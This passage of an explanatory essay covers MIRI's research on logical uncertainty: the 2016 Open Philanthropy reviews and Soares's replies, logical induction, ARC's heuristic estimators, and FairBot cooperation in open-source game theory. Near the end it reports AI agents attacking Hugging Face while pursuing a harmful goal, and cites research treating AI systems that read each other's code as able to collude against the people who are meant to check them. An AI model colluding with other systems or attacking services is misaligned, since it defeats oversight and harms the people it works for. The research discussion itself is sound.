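They also looked for problems that people could not safely hand over to an AI. A designer who understands Bayesian inference can ask an AI for faster approximations to it, but one who had never heard of probability theory could only ask for good ways to revise confidence and would have trouble judging the answer.

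### The reviews of 2016

While considering a grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy asked eight outside experts and four of its own technical advisers to assess recent MIRI papers. Its *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews. All three papers came before logical induction, MIRI's main result on the subject, so the reviews do not assess it.

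*Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, received the warmest review. It implemented a form of self-trust in a working theorem prover. The prover can reason about a program that checks proofs about another such program, and so on for n levels. Each further level needs a stronger assumption about the existence of very large sets, so any chain of successors still ends. An outside expert called the work an important milestone and guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. But the paper did not apply the method to actual self-updating software.

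Two of Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that the problem mattered for AI. One expected AI systems to rely on rules of thumb and use logic only when it helped. The other agreed with the scepticism in Christiano's essay on stable self-improvement and gave two further reasons:

- A probabilistic reasoner could judge its own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use, and would probably not face the Löbian obstacle.
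- The recent history of AI suggested that designers would train systems to reason well without understanding how they did it, so their reliability would be a matter for experiment.

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, MIRI's executive director, Soares (2016), replied to the reviews point by point. He mostly accepted the first reason, since people manage to trust themselves most of the time, and described logical induction as an attempt to turn that intuition into mathematics. He disagreed that rules of thumb make the theory unnecessary. He argued that a rule of thumb that approximates a failing method will probably fail too, and that paradoxes of self-reference are not limited to systems that prove theorems.

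The formal results give each side some support. A logical inductor's trust in its later beliefs avoids the Löbian obstacle, but agents that use probabilities can still put off pressing the button forever. That failure requires an endless series of agents, so it is weak evidence about what a real system would do.

#### Objections to inductive coherence

An outside expert who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* liked the general area but gave five reasons for not finding the results very interesting. Logical induction answers some of them.

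| Objection to inductive coherence | After logical induction |
|---|---|
| Nothing shows that its conditions are the right ones | They follow from one requirement, that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits |
| The algorithm takes doubly exponential time | The new algorithm is also impractical |
| Nobody can tell how close a given estimate is to its final value | Still true, since no computable rate of convergence covers every theorem |
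| The final value may mean little when the axioms leave a sentence open | Partly answered: the value is strictly between 0 and 1, and simple sentences cannot get very low values |
| There is no obvious way to include prior beliefs | Partly answered: conditioning on a sentence gives another logical inductor |

Soares defended the running time by saying that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. No program can compute Solomonoff's prior, so he took "doubly exponential" mainly to mean "computable", which was progress. This is a fair reply to the second objection but not to the third. A decision-maker with an hour to think needs to know how far to trust the estimate they have at the end of that hour, and a faster computer would not help them judge that.

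One of Open Philanthropy's advisers thought the paper treated strength as if it were safety. A reasoner that misses a pattern can still be safe if it is suitably unsure, but inductive coherence allows a reasoner to be certain of something false today, as long as it eventually corrects itself. The adviser preferred research on specific faults in real learning systems, such as the overconfidence of Q-learning, a method that learns from experience how valuable each action is.

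To see how this overconfidence arises, suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher estimate is −1 only when both are too low, which happens a quarter of the time, and is otherwise 1. A learner that uses the higher estimate therefore values its best action at 0.5 on average. Double Q-learning corrects this by choosing the action with one set of estimates and valuing it with another. If the errors in the two sets are independent, the average estimate is the correct value, 0. Soares agreed that this was valuable research, but expected the machine learning community to do it without MIRI's help.

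The same adviser thought that studying a real system would easily give stronger results about convergence. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, estimates its chance of winning from each position. If it can win from position B and can move from A to B, it can also win from A. With more searching and a larger network, its estimates should come to reflect such relations. The comparison is useful, but a reasoner about mathematics also has to discover which sentences are related, whereas the rules of Go determine in advance which positions are related.

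#### Predictions with long delays

The third paper, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, got the harshest reviews. One outside expert thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two. Another found gaps in the proof of the main theorem and asked why the paper had not used the exponentially weighted average, a standard method. It gives each forecaster a weight that shrinks exponentially as the forecaster's errors add up, and predicts the weighted average of the forecasts.

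Soares answered with an example from the paper, in which outcomes come in ever longer blocks. A fair coin decides whether a block is all 1s or all 0s, and the learner sees the outcomes only when the block ends. Suppose the blocks have lengths 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and the fourth was all 1s. There are three forecasters:

- One always predicts 1. It was wrong at most 111 times, so its squared errors total at most 111.
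- One always predicts 0. Its total is at least 1,000.
- One always predicts 1/2, which is the best forecast. Its total is 1,111/4, or about 278.

If each forecaster's weight is e to the power of minus its total, the first forecaster now has at least e¹⁶⁶ times the weight of the third. So the learner predicts almost exactly 1 throughout the next block, although the coin is just as likely to make that block all 0s. The learner gets no feedback until it has made all 10,000 predictions, and then the same thing can happen in the block after that. The standard method fails here, so the paper's problem was less trivial than the reviewers thought.

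The gaps in the proof were more serious. Before the reviews, Soares had said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result incorrect. Afterwards he accepted that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications.

He also agreed that neither this paper nor *Inductive Coherence* was very compelling by itself, and thought the interesting part was that their methods did not fit together. The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* had thought work on this conflict might lead to something more exciting. Logical induction resolved the conflict the same year. This is good evidence that MIRI had chosen a productive mathematical problem, but much weaker evidence that the answer matters for safety.

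### What the two sides disagreed about

Soares and the advisers all expected that, by default, nobody would have a principled understanding of how the first AI systems smarter than humans reasoned, so he did not think they disagreed about how people would build AI. He thought it would be very hard to make such systems safe without that understanding, and believed the advisers were more optimistic about this. He also thought basic research could change which kind of AI came first, which he believed the advisers considered less likely than he did.

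Ten years later, the advisers' expectation about how people would build AI looks right. In *Math for AI Safety*, which invites mathematicians to work on the subject, Levine (2026) writes that engineers often cannot follow how the systems they train think, except by reading the text the systems produce while reasoning. Investigators relied on such text when AI agents attacked the website Hugging Face in July 2026. Basic research on logical uncertainty has not changed how developers build AI, although Soares had hoped it might.

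That does not show that the advisers were right about safety. The attack supports part of Soares's case, because it is a reason to worry about capable systems that their makers do not understand. But it is not evidence that a theory of logical uncertainty would have helped. The problem was the agents' goal, and a reasoner that assigns excellent probabilities can still pursue a harmful goal.

In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of technical research because it no longer expected researchers to solve AI alignment in time. This was a judgment about the time left for alignment research as a whole, so it is little evidence either way about whether the work on logical uncertainty was sound.

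### Estimates that new arguments can revise

Christiano later took a different approach to uncertainty about mathematics. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he founded, proposed looking for a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments about it and returns a best estimate based on those arguments. It would start from the presumption of independence, treating two things as unrelated until an argument shows a connection.

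Garrabrant and colleagues open their paper with a puzzle about the twin prime conjecture. In 2014 Yitang Zhang published a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other. The proof made them want to raise their confidence in the conjecture, but they did not know by how much.

If N is a random number of about a thousand digits, N and N + 2 each have about a 1 in 2,303 chance of being prime. What is the chance that both are prime?

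| Argument taken into account | Estimated chance that both are prime |
|---|---|
| None, so treat the two as independent | 1 in 5.3 million |
| N and N + 2 are both odd or both even | 1 in 2.7 million |
| N and N + 2 are never both multiples of 3 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| N and N + 2 are never both multiples of 5 | 1 in 3.8 million |
| The same point for every larger prime | 1 in 4.0 million |

The second row doubles the estimate, because the chance that both numbers are odd is 1/2, while assuming independence gives 1/4. The third row lowers the estimate by a quarter. Assuming independence gives a chance of 4/9 that neither number is a multiple of 3, but exactly one of them is a multiple of 3 two thirds of the time, so the true chance is 1/3. None of these steps proves whether a particular pair is prime, and a later argument could change the estimate again.

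This approach addresses one weakness of logical induction, which can't use relevant arguments until its traders find them. Here, the user chooses the question and supplies the arguments. However, the table relies on a person who knows which arguments to use and how to combine them. ARC's 2022 proposal did not include a general estimator that could do this for any quantity.

The approach also assumes that striking mathematical patterns have explanations. In 2025 ARC stated a version of this assumption precisely, as the computational no-coincidence conjecture. It concerns reversible circuits, which turn each string of 3n bits into a string of the same length, with no two inputs giving the same output. We ask whether any input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros.

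There are 2²ⁿ inputs of this kind, and a random output ends in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so we should expect about 2ⁿ matches. If n is 10, that is about 1,000 matches among a million inputs, and the chance of finding none is roughly e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A circuit with no matches would therefore be an extraordinary coincidence unless its structure explained it.

The conjecture says that some fast program can check such explanations. Every circuit with no matches must have a reasonably short piece of text that makes the program accept it, and 99% of random circuits must have no text that does this. The text need not be a proof, since the program may wrongly accept a few circuits that do have matches. If the conjecture is false, some extreme coincidences have no quickly checkable explanation, and we could not expect a heuristic estimator to account for them. ARC hopes eventually to explain the behaviour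 of neural networks in a similar way, but the conjecture concerns much simpler objects.

### Predicting another program

Levine suggests a use for logical induction that is closer to the original workshops. Suppose two programs play the prisoner's dilemma once, after reading each other's code. FairBot, a program from the work on cooperation that followed the April 2013 workshop, cooperates exactly when it finds a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots might seem bound to wait for each other forever, but Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate:

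1. Let φ be "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If PA proves φ, each FairBot will eventually find a proof that the other cooperates, and so will cooperate itself. PA can prove this, so it proves "if PA proves φ, then φ".
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ. The FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

A practical FairBot has to limit its search to proofs of at most some length k. It cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, so it defects against a cooperative program whose cooperation takes a longer proof to establish. Levine proposes that an agent could use a logical inductor's price for "the opponent cooperates" as its degree of confidence while it searches for a proof.

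Suppose the agent meets a new opponent each day, taken in order from an efficiently computable list of programs that PA proves will cooperate. The agent will come to expect their cooperation before it sees the proofs. But it has no such guarantee about a single unfamiliar opponent, which is when it most needs one.

The opponent may also respond to the price. If each day's opponent cooperates exactly when the agent's price for its cooperation is below 0.5, the price approaches 0.5, as it does for the liar sentences. If two agents share a market and each cooperates only when the price of the other's cooperation is above 0.5, they cooperate when both prices are near 1 and defect when both are near 0. Either way the prices are accurate, so no trader can profit by correcting them, and logical induction does not determine which outcome occurs. The open problem that Levine attaches to this topic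 is how much longer the proof that Löb's theorem guarantees can be than the proof it starts from. An answer would help to show how large k must be for two limited FairBots to cooperate.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives each program a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. An agent might know only which company made its opponent, for example. Reading the opponent's code would remove this uncertainty, whereas the agent in Levine's proposal has read the code and still can't tell what the program will do.

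In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, programs that knew more about each other cooperated more. The researchers treat this as a danger because the cooperating programs stand for AI systems that collude when they are supposed to check one another. Levine also warns that agents that can read each other's code could collude against the people they work for. An agent with good probabilities about other programs would be better at finding partners for either kind of collusion.
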